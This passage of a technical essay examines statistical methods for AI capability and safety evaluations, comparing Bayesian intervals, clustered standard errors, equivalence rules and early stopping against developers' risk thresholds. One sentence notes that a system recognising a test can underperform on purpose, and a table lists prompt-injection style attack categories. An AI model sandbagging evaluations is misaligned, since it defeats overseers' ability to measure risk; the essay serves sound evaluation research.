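Thresholds for dangerous skills may be lower than 25%. The running example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets the threshold at writing code that spreads through a computer network and causes damage 10% of the time. Suppose an evaluator adopts this threshold and tests an AI system once on each of 20 such tasks, and the system fails them all.

The usual standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is zero when p is zero. The resulting confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%, which Bowyer and colleagues give as an example of false certainty. A Bayesian analysis avoids this. A Beta(1, b) prior and 20 failures give a Beta(1, 20+b) posterior, and the area under that curve above 10% is

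P(θ > 0.1) = 0.9^(20+b)

The probability that the threshold has been crossed is 0.109 under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and 0.047 under Beta(1, 9). A probability is more useful than "0 out of 20" because a decision-maker can weigh it against the harm of a miss or a false alarm. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is 0.10, so the same data would justify acting under the first prior but not the second.

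Neither prior looks unreasonable. Before any testing, the uniform prior gives a 90% probability that the system is above the threshold, although it sounds neutral. Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, gives 39%. An analyst might defend Beta(1, 9) by pointing to the poor results of earlier systems, but newer systems tend to be better, so a prior based on old ones makes the analyst more likely to miss that a system has crossed the threshold.

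The two analysts also differ on how close the decision is. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, an analyst with the uniform prior expects a loss of 0.89 from acting and 0.98 from not acting, which is almost a tie. With Beta(1, 9), the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.42, so acting looks like a clear mistake.

More testing can resolve this. Using Beta(1, 9) instead of the uniform prior is equivalent to adding eight failures to the data. The table shows how many failures in a row would bring the exceedance probability below the cut-off.

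| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 9) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 times | 0.10 | 21 | 13 |
| 19 times | 0.05 | 28 | 20 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | 43 | 35 |

At a cut-off of 0.10, one more task is enough for both priors to lead to the same decision. If the system fails it, the probabilities fall to 0.098 and 0.042, and no action is needed under either prior. If it passes, they rise to 0.34 and 0.18, and action is needed under both. At a cut-off of 0.05, it would take eight more failures before no action was needed under either prior. The probabilities converge more slowly than the decisions, and come within one percentage point of each other only after 18 more failures.

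The zero in the first row should concern evaluators because, with that prior and equal costs, the system is cleared before it attempts a single task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on the threshold when designing the evaluation, and evaluators should agree on the prior and the cost ratio then too. If they can't run more tasks, they can report the verdict under both priors or use the formal sensitivity checks described later.

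If the analyst estimates this probability from draws instead of the formula, an effective sample size of 1,000 gives a simulation error of about 0.01, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.109 from the cut-off.

Lower thresholds require much more testing. With a uniform prior and a cut-off of 0.10, clearing a system takes 229 straight failures for a 1% threshold and 2,301 for a 0.1% threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows the same pattern for red-teaming, where testers try to get an AI system to produce harmful output. It compares an elevated rate of harmful output with a rate half as high. If the elevated rate is 1%, 458 prompts with no harmful output reduce the odds that the system has the elevated rate by a factor of ten. If it is 0.1%, even 520 such prompts reduce those odds by only 23%.

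A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. If a dangerous system would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failure divides the odds of danger by nine. Kaur calculates that getting the same evidence from prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time would take about 4,400 prompts.

### Success on which tasks?

A success rate refers to a set of tasks, and its uncertainty depends on which set the decision concerns. That set might be the tasks in the evaluation, further tasks of the same kind, or tasks in a new domain. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the first set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the second "generalized accuracy". The 0-of-20 calculation concerned further tasks of the same kind and treated the 20 tasks as a random sample of them.

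Suppose a system attempts 50 tasks ten times each and passes 40% of the attempts, and the threshold is 50%. As before, v is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and m is the average of p(1−p) within tasks. Take v as 0.15 and m as 0.09, and suppose that average scores in different domains have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Using normal approximations:

| Target | What adds uncertainty | Standard error | Probability of exceeding 50% |
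|---|---|---|---|
| These 50 tasks | Luck on each attempt | 1.3 points | Almost 0 |
| Further tasks of the same kind | Also the choice of tasks | 5.6 points | 0.04 |
| Tasks in a new domain | Also differences between domains | 22 points | 0.32 |

Each target keeps the uncertainty of the one above it and adds more. The last target adds a lot because the tested domain or the new one could be unusually easy or hard for the system. At a cut-off of 0.10, the evaluator would act only if the decision concerned a new domain.

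The evaluation can provide estimates of v and m, but if it covers only one domain, it provides no information about how much domains differ. The 15 points then come entirely from the prior. A precise-looking exceedance probability for a new domain may therefore depend mostly on an assumption.

The three-level PyMC model from earlier can produce draws for any of these targets. This code estimates the probability that the average success rate in a new domain exceeds 10%:

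```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import expit          # converts logits to probabilities

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
post = draws["posterior"]
mu = post["mu"].values.ravel()
sd_domain = post["sd_domain"].values.ravel()
sd_task = post["sd_task"].values.ravel()

new_domain = rng.normal(mu, sd_domain)   # one new domain per draw
new_tasks = rng.normal(new_domain[:, None], sd_task[:, None],
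                       size=(mu.size, 1000))
rate = expit(new_tasks).mean(axis=1)     # average over 1,000 new tasks
print((rate > 0.10).mean())              # exceedance probability
```

For new tasks in a domain already tested, the analyst replaces `new_domain` with that domain's fitted logit in each draw. For the tested tasks, they average the fitted success probabilities without simulating new ones.

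All three targets assume that the system will be used the way it was tested. Kaur points out that a measured rate also depends on the elicitation procedure (how testers try to bring out the behaviour) and on the scoring rule. Someone with better prompts or tools might get a higher success rate from the same system. A system that recognises a test can also underperform on purpose, and then 20 failures may share a single cause. The posterior won't include any of this uncertainty unless the analyst models it.

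### When two systems count as equal

Developers also assess new systems by comparing them with older ones. For example, Anthropic based its low estimate of alignment risk for Claude Opus 5 partly on the finding that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Supporting such a claim requires evidence that the two systems perform about equally, not just a failure to find a difference.

Luettgau and colleagues propose comparing systems by their 95% credible intervals, each the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior. If the intervals don't overlap, the systems differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, the systems perform equally. Luettgau and colleagues present this as an advantage over conventional significance tests, which can't provide evidence of no difference.

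The rule fails on simple examples. The table compares the rule's verdicts with the posterior probability, under uniform priors, that the two success rates are within five percentage points of each other.

| Passes, system A | Passes, system B | Interval A | Interval B | Verdict of the rule | Probability of a gap under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1 of 2 | 40–60% | 9–91% | Equal | 15% |
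| 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 40–60% | 23–77% | Equal | 25% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 | 47–53% | 48–54% | Inconclusive | 96% |

In the second row, the systems count as equal under the rule even though there is a 75% probability that they differ by more than five points. Testing system B less widens its interval, which makes it more likely to contain A's. An evaluator could therefore get a result of "equal" by collecting almost no data on B. In the third row, there is strong evidence that the systems are close, but they don't count as equal because neither interval contains the other.

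The rule can also miss clear differences. If system A passes 50 of 100 tasks and system B passes 64 of 100, their intervals overlap, so the result is inconclusive. But the posterior probability that B is better is about 98%.

A better test uses the difference between the two systems' success rates. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, subtracts one rate from the other in every posterior draw, and reports the share of draws in which the difference is within the margin. Both rates should come from the same fitted model. If the systems attempted the same tasks, uncertainty about task difficulty affects both rates and partly cancels in the difference. Comparing separate intervals doesn't account for this cancellation.

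To decide whether a new system is no more capable than an old one, the evaluator needs only the probability that the new system is better by more than the margin. As before, the evaluator can compare this probability with a cut-off based on how bad each kind of error would be.

### How developers word their thresholds

All of these calculations require a numerical threshold. Most developers' policies compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But the thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly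 help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to advance as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, plausibly because of automated research. Even so, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a system has passed a threshold.

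Google's framework comes closer to providing a safety margin. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to warn that a system may reach a critical level before its next full assessment, and Google can adjust them if the buffer becomes too small. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two tiers, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a system that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a system that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups evaluations by the tier they help to assess. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI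 self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. Readers can't tell from the tier alone how close either system was to the High threshold.

When developers do mention uncertainty, they often express it in words rather than numbers. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the system fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims about misalignment with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Using these phrases is more honest than giving a flat verdict, but "some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 30% probability that the system is over the threshold, and those would lead to opposite decisions at a cut-off of 10%.

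The EU's Code of Practice calls for clear, measurable thresholds with safety margins for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% for quantitative thresholds because the developer had not defined any.

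A threshold decision doesn't need an exceedance probability when the question is whether a system can do something at all, because one verified success is enough to answer it. For example, InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the system found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits.

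Other thresholds depend on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future systems and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that this system had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A posterior for one system's current success rate therefore couldn't have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Thresholds could also be defined by time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a system can complete.

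To apply the cost-based rule to a verbal threshold, an evaluator has to estimate how well the benchmark result indicates the real capability. Return to the system that failed all 20 tasks, and suppose experts think a system above the 10% mark has a 60% probability of providing significant help to an attacker, while one below it has a 5% probability. The probability that this system provides such help is then

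0.60 × P(θ > 0.1) + 0.05 × P(θ ≤ 0.1)

which is 0.110 under the uniform prior and 0.076 under Beta(1, 9). The priors still disagree at a cut-off of 0.10. And however many more tasks the system fails, the result can't fall below 0.05, because the experts allowed for the benchmark missing the capability. If a miss is more than 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is below 0.05, and no result on this benchmark could clear the system.

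## Measured gains over simpler error bars

An evaluator can put error bars on a score without choosing a prior. The ordinary standard error takes one line of code, and other non-Bayesian methods can correct most of its faults. Several studies compare Bayesian intervals with these alternatives, but they often use a hierarchical model that both accounts for the grouping of tasks and adds a prior, so either change could explain a better result.

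### Intervals for a single success rate

The table shows 95% intervals for the success rate of a system that attempts 20 tasks once each and passes either none or three.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 30.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 30% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 5.4% to 36.3% |

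On a 20-question benchmark, a 95% interval computed from the standard error has zero width if the model passes no questions, and extends below zero, which is impossible for a pass rate, if it passes three. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark of that size. The bootstrap resamples the observed results with replacement thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width when the model passes no questions.

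The Wilson interval contains every success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the score. Its centre is the score after adding 1.92 passes and 1.92 failures to the data. A uniform prior adds one of each, which is why the Bayesian interval is so similar to the Wilson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for every success rate, so it is usually wider than necessary.

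### Clustered standard errors

Much of the recent debate starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so the standard error measures how far the score might be from the average over that population. For large benchmarks, he recommends the ordinary standard error formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

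The ordinary formula assumes independent questions, but a reading test may ask a dozen questions about the same passage. If a system misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Apart from a negligible correction, it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c D_c² )

where n is the number of questions and D_c is the sum, over the questions in cluster c, of each score minus the overall average. When results within a cluster tend to agree, their deviations add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. When they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error.

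Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic systems on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

If the clustered standard error for DROP is right, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true score only about 48% of the time, even though the benchmark has nearly 10,000 questions. When every cluster has g questions, the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error is √(1 + (g−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. MGSM has ten questions per cluster, so its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28.

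Miller also recommends comparing two systems on the same questions by subtracting their scores question by question. Both systems tend to score low on the same questions, so much of the variation cancels. In his example, the scores have a correlation of 0.5. By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so an unpaired comparison would need twice as many questions to be equally precise. The paper's text, however, gives the reduction in variance as a third.

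These methods are old, but evaluators still often leave them out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value roughly 57% to 76% of the time. *evalci* (2026) packages clustered standard errors and related methods in a Python library and describes all of its routines as decades old. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios and then attempts within each scenario. Resampling only the attempts would miss the variation in difficulty between scenarios.

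None of this requires a prior. A Bayesian model that ignored which DROP questions share a passage would understate the uncertainty just as much as the ordinary standard error does.

### Simulations with known success rates

Miller's clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this approximation works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates from a chosen distribution, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 datasets per experiment. For each dataset they calculated intervals at 100 levels from 80% to 99.5% and recorded how often the intervals contained the true rate.

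They did this in five settings:

| Setting | Standard error and bootstrap | Other non-Bayesian methods | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, independent questions | Too narrow | Wilson: about right; Clopper-Pearson: too wide | About right |
| One system, clustered questions | Too narrow, even with clustered standard errors | None suited to clusters | About right |
| Two systems, independent results | Too narrow | Fisher's exact test, for the odds ratio: too wide | About right |
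| Two systems, same questions | Too narrow | None suited to pairs | Best of those tested |
| F1 score, which combines two error rates | Too narrow | None | About right |

In the simplest setting, 95% intervals based on the standard error contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Coverage was much worse for smaller datasets, partly because the interval has zero width, and so misses the true rate, when a model passes every question or none. When the true rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2/(N+1). Coverage therefore can't exceed 50% for 3 questions, 82% for 10, 94% for 30 or 98% for 100. At 100 questions, zero-width intervals account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses.

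The results for clustered and paired questions matter more for AI evaluations, because no simple interval like Wilson's works for them. Bowyer and colleagues modelled clustered questions with a Beta-binomial that has one overall success rate θ and one concentration κ, like the earlier model for repeated attempts. For paired questions, they gave each system its own success rate and added a correlation between the two systems' results.

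Both models had so few unknowns that Bowyer and colleagues could fit them without Stan or PyMC. They drew 10,000 values from the prior, weighted each by the likelihood and resampled. The slowest calculation took 200 milliseconds.

### A prior that matched the simulated data

The main experiments drew the true success rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior. The likelihood was also correct, so the Bayesian intervals were guaranteed to have good average coverage, apart from computational errors. The experiments show how badly the alternatives can do, but they are a weak test of the Bayesian intervals.

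Bowyer and colleagues also tested the uniform prior when it did not match how the true success rates were generated. They drew the rates from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed them at values such as 95%. For independent questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though this mostly disappeared with more data. For clustered questions, coverage stayed close to ideal. For paired questions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the paired standard error, and the two had very similar coverage when both systems had the same fixed success rate.

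These runs show that a vague prior does little harm when the truth is more concentrated than the prior. They don't test a confident prior centred on the wrong value. Suppose the roles in one of the experiments are reversed, so that the true success rate is 50% and the analyst's prior is Beta(20, 100), the distribution that Bowyer and colleagues used for weak systems. With 30 questions, the 95% credible interval never contains the truth, because it would end at about 41% even if the system passed all 30. With 100 questions, the coverage is still practically zero, while a uniform prior would give about 95%.

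The clustered experiments have a similar gap because they tested a mismatch only in θ, not a wrong prior on κ, which controls how strongly results in a cluster agree. Their distribution for κ gives an average within-cluster correlation of about 0.60, roughly twice the value implied by Miller's result for MGSM. This made the test especially hard for methods that ignore clusters.

The comparison also used the clustered standard error without its usual small-sample correction. With five clusters of equal size and roughly normal averages, Miller's formula with a multiplier of 1.96 gives about 85% coverage. Increasing the standard error by a factor of √(5/4) and replacing 1.96 with 2.78, from the t distribution, restores 95%. Averages of passes and failures can be far from normal, so the correction might not be enough, but it would have made the comparison fairer. For independent comparisons,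 Bowyer and colleagues also left out an interval by Robert Newcombe that combines two Wilson intervals. They considered it hard to implement and believed standard libraries lacked it, although the Python package statsmodels includes it.

### How much comes from the hierarchical structure

To isolate the effect of the structure, one can compare Bayesian models with and without it. The study of adversarial prompts by Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues allows this. They tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four sets of attacks, running each combination 25 times. Their method assumes that prompts in the same cluster share a success rate, and it treats the number of clusters as unknown. These are the mean absolute prediction errors for Mamba-2.8B:

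| Attack | Sample mean, no prior | Bayesian, one rate | Bayesian, one rate per prompt | Bayesian, clusters found by software | Bayesian, clusters labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal control codes | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Endless repetition | 22.0 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Instructions hidden in a translation task | 22.8 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| Invented software packages | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

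Without clusters, the Bayesian models predict no better than the plain sample mean. The reported improvements of 4% to 73% come almost entirely from the clusters. A non-Bayesian method that averaged the results in each cluster might have achieved much of the gain.

The test also suits the clustered model, because Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that every fold contained prompts from the known clusters. It therefore measures how well the model predicts new prompts from those clusters. For the terminal-code attacks, the clustered model's 95% interval is 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40% for the sample mean. The model's interval is narrower, even though clustering reduces the effective number of independent prompts, because the model averages over the existing clusters and does not account for kinds of attack missing from the benchmark.

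A broader comparison from 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, covers four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a bootstrap of whole clusters and hierarchical Bayesian models. It uses two question-answering cases and one agent benchmark. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could make systems look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

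Some of this apparent bias may arise because the methods estimate different quantities. A hierarchical model can estimate performance in a typical domain instead of the average over all questions.

The stability result seems to involve the prior, but stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Suppose a small dataset estimates an effect with a standard error of 1 logit, and the prior on the effect is Normal(0, 0.5). The posterior mean is then a fifth of the raw estimate. If the true effect is 0.1 logits, the posterior mean typically misses it by about 0.2, compared with 1 for the raw estimate. If the true effect is 2 logits, the posterior mean typically misses it by 1.6, more than the raw estimate does. The fourfold gain in stability is useful if most effects are small, but showing a gain in accuracy would require a simulation with known effects.

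### Hierarchical models without priors

The most direct test of Bayesian inference would compare it with the same hierarchical model fitted without priors on its means and standard deviations. Statisticians call this a mixed model and usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the data most probable. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas as special cases and extends them to more than two systems.

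NIST used mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It compared the mixed models with a simple average and with a method that averages repeated attempts at each question. For generalized accuracy, meaning performance on further questions of the same kind, all three methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the tested questions only, the simple average's intervals were far too wide because they included uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the questions were fixed. Some pairs of systems differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

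NIST notes that mixed models need more assumptions and that their advantage depends on a well-specified model. But they provide information that an average can't. For example, systems averaged about 83% on both a table task and a logical fallacies task from BIG-Bench Hard. Scores differed more between questions on the table task, while answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies task.

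In its summary, NIST reports confidence intervals but doesn't say whether the fits are Bayesian. Analysts can fit mixed models with or without Bayesian methods, so the narrower intervals are evidence for modelling the structure of the data, not specifically for using priors, Stan or PyMC.

Bayesian inference has a clearer advantage when there are few groups. Suppose five domains have a between-group standard deviation τ equal to the sampling error of each domain's score. A standard way to estimate τ² is to subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance between domains, and to use zero if the result is negative. This estimate is zero in about 26% of datasets. The analyst would then treat all five domains as identical and report intervals that are too narrow. A Bayesian model averages over the values of τ that are plausible given the data and prior, instead of fixing τ at zero.

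Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, chose Bayesian estimation for this reason. They analysed agent leaderboards on which the same language model runs through different scaffolds, the software that connects it to tools. Most of their main benchmarks have only two scaffolds, and none has more than three. They estimated how reliably a leaderboard ranks systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a language model with a particular scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the language models themselves. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability for language models by at most about 0.10.

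Hardy and colleagues recalculate the reliability for every posterior draw, so their estimate includes the uncertainty about each source of variation. That uncertainty is very large with two scaffolds. For two normally distributed values, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed standard deviation. The benefit therefore depends on a sensible prior on the standard deviation to rule out the extreme values.

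### Replacing Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that a system solves a task at least once in k attempts. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. They give each question its own uniform prior, so a question with s passes in N attempts has a posterior mean of (s+1)/(N+2). Averaged over the questions, this is

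estimate = (N × average score + 1) / (N + 2)

When every system makes the same number of attempts, this formula ranks them exactly as their plain average scores do. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that the prior therefore can't improve the ranking.

One study ran 11 language models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per question, and measured how many attempts each method needed to converge to the final ranking. On HMMT, the Bayesian estimate needed about 44 attempts on average and Pass@k about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On two years of AIME, Pass@k often failed to converge.

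The final ranking in this comparison came from the average score, which puts Pass@k at a disadvantage. Suppose system A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while system B has a 40% chance on every task. A has the higher average, 50% against 40%, but B's Pass@8 is 98% and A's is still 50%. Both rankings are correct, but an evaluator worried about an attacker who can retry might care more about Pass@8. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* keeps Pass@k as the target and pools information across tasks to estimate it with fewer attempts. It estimates the shared prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes.

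Because Hariri and colleagues' formula doesn't pool information across questions, its estimates can be far from the observed score. If a system passes 27 of 30 questions with one attempt each, the observed score is 90%, but the formula estimates a success rate of 63%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 72%. Although a uniform prior is vague about each question, 30 independent uniform priors imply that the average success rate is very probably between 40% and 60%. With 80 attempts per question, the same 90% score gives an estimate of 89%. The prior doesn't change the ranking of systems at any number of attempts, but with few attempts, the estimate and interval shouldn't be used to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.

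### Stopping an evaluation early

A Bayesian analyst can check the posterior after every batch of results and stop when it is precise enough. Under the assumed model, the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it needs no correction for repeated checks. Ordinary confidence intervals need such a correction, which non-Bayesian sequential methods have provided since the 1940s.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that uses PyMC to decide when to stop an evaluation. The evaluator sets a target width, such as 5 percentage points for a 97% credible interval. The package regularly fits a hierarchical model as data come in, and ends the evaluation when the credible interval is narrower than the target or when further data have almost stopped narrowing it.

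Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Pilditch ran all the planned attempts and had the package record where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the scores at that point differed from the full scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail scores, the savings would have been 59% to 84%.

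The saving depends on the baseline. Ten attempts at each of 200 items make 2,000 attempts, so an evaluator who planned one attempt per item would save 90% without any adaptive method. The advantage of optstop is that it can determine during the run how many repeats are worthwhile.

Pilditch separately tested the coverage of the model for pass-or-fail scores on 675 simulated datasets, each with 20, 50 or 100 items and ten attempts per item. For rates between 10% and 90%, nominal 94% intervals contained the true population average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to "finite-sample calibration", but a difference in targets explains it almost exactly.

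The simulation drew each item's success rate from a beta distribution with mean μ and κ = 10. For J items, the choice of items contributes a variance of μ(1−μ)/(11J) to the average score, and chance variation in the ten attempts adds the same amount. The package averages the fitted success rates of the tested items, so its intervals account only for the chance variation. For the population average, these intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2, which would reduce 94% coverage to 82%. The same calculation predicts an average interval width of 7.1 percentage points, and the simulation gave 7.0.

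In NIST's terms, these intervals describe benchmark accuracy, but the simulation compared them with generalized accuracy. Real agent tasks often vary more than the simulated items did. In the earlier example of 50 tasks with ten attempts each, where v = 0.15 and m = 0.09, the intervals' coverage of accuracy on further tasks would fall to about 35%. Simulating new items from the fitted distribution in each posterior draw would address this, but the evaluation would then often need more items before it could stop.

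Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare, because a run of failures makes the interval narrow. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target becomes 1 point. In a simple beta model with a uniform prior, reaching a 1-point width takes 348 straight failures, compared with 68 for a 5-point width. That is still far fewer than the 2,301 failures calculated earlier for clearing a system at a 0.1% threshold with a cut-off of 0.10. For a threshold decision, it would be better to stop when the exceedance probability is clearly above or below the cut-off.

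## How priors in hierarchical models can mislead

Most of the simulations described so far used priors that matched how the data were generated, so they couldn't show how much damage a bad prior does. A hierarchical model needs several priors, and most of them are on logits or standard deviations of logits, which few people have intuitions about. Some of these priors also continue to influence the results no matter how many attempts the evaluation contains.

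### Vague on the wrong scale

An analyst who wants the data to decide may choose a very wide prior for the logit of a success rate, such as Normal(0, 10). Converting some common priors into probabilities gives the following:

| Prior on the logit | Success rate below 1% or above 99% | Success rate between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1) | Almost 0 | 97% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) | 0.2% | 86% |
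| Normal(0, 5) | 36% | 34% |
| Normal(0, 10) | 65% | 17% |

A Normal(0, 10) prior on the logit scale puts most of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%, because those two cutoffs are less than half a standard deviation from its centre. A uniform prior on the success rate becomes a bell-shaped curve on the logit scale with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so Normal(0, 1.5) is much closer to uniform over success rates.

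The wide prior can reverse a decision about whether a system exceeds a threshold. For the system that failed 20 tasks in a row, the probability of a success rate above 10% is 0.109 under a uniform prior, about 0.19 under Normal(0, 1.5) and about 0.005 under Normal(0, 10). The last figure is low enough that the system would be cleared even if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The 20 failures rule out success rates near 1, so most of the remaining probability under the wide prior is near 0. The ten straight passes earlier had the same effect in the opposite direction.

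The same goes for priors on effects, such as the gain from more reasoning effort. Gelman (2006) remarks in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that effects on the logit scale will be smaller than 10 in most applications. An effect of 10 logits would raise a success rate of 0.7% to 99.3%. A Normal(0, 10) prior puts 32% probability on effects larger than that in either direction.

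Priors in a hierarchical model also add up. The three-level PyMC model above builds each task's logit from an overall mean, a domain effect and a task effect. Each prior looks modest, but together they give the logit a standard deviation of about 2.7 and put roughly 8% of the probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%. An analyst who looked at each prior separately would miss this, although it is reasonable for agent tasks, which systems often pass every time or fail every time.

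### The same prior with different data

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that analysts cannot judge a prior without considering the data they will use it with. In their example of 75 attempts, the choice of prior hardly matters if 40 succeed, but the analyst has to choose it very carefully if all 75 succeed.

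How much the choice of prior matters can depend on the data. With 40 successes in 75 trials, Normal(0, 1.5) and Normal(0, 10) priors on the logit both give a 95% credible interval of 42% to 64% for the success rate. With 75 successes in 75 trials, the median estimate of the failure rate is about 1 in 50 under the first prior and about 1 in 24,000 under the second. The analyst usually has to choose the prior before knowing whether the result will be one where the choice matters.

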